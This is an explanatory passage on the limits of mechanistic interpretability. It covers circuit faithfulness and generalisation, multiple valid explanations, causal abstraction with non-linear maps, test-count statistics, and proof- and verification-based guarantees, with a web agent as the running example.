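### Faithfulness, completeness and generalisation

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when a researcher ablates everything outside it. It is complete if it contains every component that contributes to the behaviour, including those that contribute only when others are missing. It generalises if it stays faithful on inputs the researcher did not use to find it. The GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects was fairly faithful but not complete.

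A circuit can also be faithful on the inputs used to find it without generalising to other inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on several variants of the same task. In one task, the prompt mentions several entities and asks about one of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first entity had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By analogy, an explanation of how an agent chooses the first link on a page might reveal little about how it chooses the eighth.

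The study tested 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. The median overlap between the circuits' strongest edges was nearly the same for two-way pairs (0.54) and one-way pairs (0.55), so comparing those edges would not have shown which pairs transferred in both directions.

Some circuits carry over to new inputs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement that scored 83 per cent for sufficiency on its original sentence template and 81 to 88 per cent on most altered versions. The exception was a version with an adverb after the object. Someone who had tested only the other versions would have had good reason to expect the circuit to work on this one too.

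### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Measurement errors can make a developer blame the wrong component. Zhang and Wang derive error bounds for their corrected gradient estimates, but they had to estimate a constant in those bounds from three points along each patch. The resulting bounds held in 82 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

Even with exact measurements, there may be more than one explanation that passes every test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations of neural networks. They used XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two of the ways to compute it are:

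- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same result, but their intermediate steps differ. When A and B are both 1, both bracketed parts are 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. It acts as an OR gate if the researcher counts everything above 0.25 as "on", and as an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.75. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 consistent readings.

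The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse as networks grew, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, which may narrow the choice further, but nobody has shown that training on many tasks leaves only one explanation.

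These are all toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations can coexist as long as each one supports good predictions and control.

A developer who cares only about prediction doesn't have to choose among the 85 circuits that explain the XOR network. Apart from the noise added in training, the network has only four inputs. The tests cover all four, and every circuit gives the same answers. An agent's tests cover a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, so two explanations that fit every tested input can predict different behaviour on a new one, and the developer then has to choose between them.

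Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) claims to prove that a different kind of description, which treats a transformer as a linear system with many modes, is unique, and gives error bounds for keeping only a few of those modes. However, a developer may not be able to understand a description even if it is unique. The tighter error bound also depends on how activations were distributed in the data, so it assumes that new inputs resemble old ones.

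### Maps that can match any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to show that a network implements an algorithm. Researchers look for a match between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network's activations, such that changing a variable and changing the matching part have the same effect on the output. Because a variable may not line up with single neurons, they first apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to the activation h. They then:

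1. compute φ(h), and assign some of the resulting numbers to the variable
2. replace those numbers with their values from another input
3. apply the inverse of φ and let the network finish its computation

The score is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Most researchers restrict φ to linear maps, in effect rotations of the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

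Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
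- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map between activations and the algorithm's variables can recover the input, compute those variables itself, and select an activation that leads to the required output. The resulting match between the algorithm and the network comes from the map's computation, so it is not evidence of how the network computes.

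The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption about distinct activations almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights and exact arithmetic. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory when a model has a large vocabulary.

In experiments, the maps worked even when the assumptions didn't hold. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for the indirect-object task whose one variable records the order of the names. Only the larger models learned the task, but a flexible map matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task.

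One reply is to allow only linear maps, but this presupposes that the model stores the variable linearly, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that choice. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, which seems to support using them. However, they also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

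Another reply is that the theorem only proves that a map exists, not that training will find one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. Testing on unfamiliar inputs can therefore expose an empty match. But since success on those inputs is the evidence for the match, a developer can't cite the match as a reason to expect that success.

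### Routes that the tests did not use

A model can have a second route to the same answer, as backup heads show. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a group of components equals the sum of the effects of patching each one separately, plus an interaction term for every subgroup of two or more. Patching components one at a time therefore can't rule out another route, and testing every group is impractical in large models.

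Researchers measured an interaction between attention heads in GPT-2 small. Corrupting the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by at least 4.7, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads therefore worked against the correct answer when the circuit was corrupted.

### A thousand tests without a failure

A developer can also count failures instead of relying on explanations. If each test step fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 steps is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. So 1,000 steps without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but these tests can't show that.

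At a rate of 0.3 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in a task of 100 independent steps is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ = 26%

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate per step | Tasks of 100 steps with a failure, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

To bring the last figure down to 1 per cent, the developer would need about 30,000 clean tests.

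An agent's steps aren't independent, because each prompt contains the history of earlier steps. If the 1,000 test steps came from 50 tasks, and the fault tends to affect either all of a task's steps or none, the developer has in effect run only 50 tests. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 5.8 per cent. In deployment, dependence can also reduce the share of tasks with a failure. If each step of a 100-step task has a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, that share could be as high as 30 per cent if no task has more than one failure, but only 0.3 per cent if failures always affect every step of a task.

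Testing whole tasks avoids this problem. If a thousand independent tasks run without a failure, the upper bound on the share of tasks that fail is about 0.3 per cent, regardless of how the steps within each task depend on one another.

Passing tests does not guarantee that an agent will work on deployed tasks from a different distribution, and deployed tasks usually do differ from the tests. Websites change, and so do prompt formats, which weakened steering in the web-agent study. Probes for harmful requests did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. An agent also creates some of its own inputs, since one wrong click can lead to pages that no successful test run reached. Suppose 2 per cent of deployed steps involve a kind of page that was missing from the tests, and the agent fails on half of them. The failure rate is then at least 1 per cent, and if the steps were independent, at least 63 per cent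 of 100-step tasks would contain a failure. Running more of the same tests would not reveal these failures, because the tests don't include that kind of page.

### Proofs built from explanations

An explanation could in principle support a claim about inputs that nobody has tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn an explanation into a proof. A program uses the model's weights to calculate a lower bound on its accuracy over a stated set of inputs, and a mathematical argument shows that the bound holds. The explanation makes the program faster because it shows which cases the program can treat together.

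Their model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward block. It reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. They found that it pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next number down, then copies what it attends to. They trained 151 such models and compared several kinds of proof:

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Average accuracy proved |
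|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation (cubic) | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use all of it (sub-cubic) | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify the model further (quadratic) | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic proof relies on attention averaging over the tokens. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them. The shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations omit.

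These worst-case assumptions loosen the bounds. Suppose a model has 100 small, independent unexplained terms, each equally likely to raise or lower the correct answer's lead by 1. Together they typically shift the lead by about 10, so a lead of 50 is almost always safe. But a proof that doesn't account for how the terms combine has to allow for a shift of 100, so it fails. In one of the attempts by Gross and colleagues, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate, in which case better interpretability alone wouldn't solve the problem. They suggest arguments about typical errors as an alternative.

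Later work extended the method to networks for modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. It also reports that researchers had to write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. The paper explores whether crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, could help automate part of the proof writing.

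Because a proof like this covers the whole model, it doesn't need to assume that the explanation is the only one or that no other route exists. It still relies on the assumption about deployment. A bound of 95.3 per cent over all sequences allows errors on up to 4.7 per cent of them, and a user who mostly entered those sequences could see a much higher error rate. A proof about a web agent would also need a formal description of the web pages it might encounter, which nobody has.

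For the missing button, the harness's check against the list already gives a guarantee, because it works whatever the model does. Any proof would only have to cover a few lines of ordinary code.

### Verified circuits

Other researchers aim for guarantees over a small region of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verification program to search for any input near a given image on which the outputs of the full network and a circuit differ by more than a set amount. They remove a component only if the program proves that no such input exists.

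On four image datasets, circuits found by ordinary sampling passed this test in 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases. The verified circuits all passed, as the method requires, and were only slightly larger. However, for one dataset of small photographs, each verified circuit took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for an ordinary one. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

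*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method for attention. It can certify, for example, that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same under every small change within a stated limit. A new website is a much larger change than any such limit allows, so the certificate does not cover it.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extends verification to a model the size of GPT-2 by modifying the model. It replaces one mechanism with a short symbolic program, adjusts the rest of the model around it, and proves several properties of the resulting three-edge circuit over 1,280 fixed prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2. The approach could still be useful to a developer willing to deploy the modified model.

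Some certificates cover a circuit's structure and may be less informative about the model's errors. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), certified circuits classified 95 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 83 per cent for a baseline method and 78 per cent for the full network. Because the certified circuits were 17 points more accurate than the network, they must have disagreed with it on at least 17 per cent of the pictures. They therefore do not reproduce many of the mistakes that a developer would want to explain.

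### Better odds instead of proof

Programmers rarely prove their repairs correct, and interpretability need not meet a stricter standard. An explanation is worth having if it makes a repair more likely to work on new inputs, even though all four premises remain uncertain. Showing that it does so requires evidence from new inputs.

The developer could use the explanation to predict which new websites will cause bad clicks, record the predictions before running the agent, and compare them with those of a simple probe. To judge a repair, they could run the agent on new tasks with the repair and with a better prompt instead, and compare the number of failures. They would need about 430 tasks with each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 5 per cent, and about 4,700 with each for a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent. A company could run either test,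 and neither requires the explanation to be unique or complete.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence from arithmetic. It located the circuit that models use for problems written in digits, then measured how strongly they engaged it on problems written in words. Engagement predicted which individual problems a model would solve at least as well as probes trained on thousands of examples did. Models almost always failed when they didn't engage the circuit, but they could still fail when they did. A developer could therefore use such a measure to stop an agent before a likely mistake, but normal engagement wouldn't show that the agent's next step was correct.
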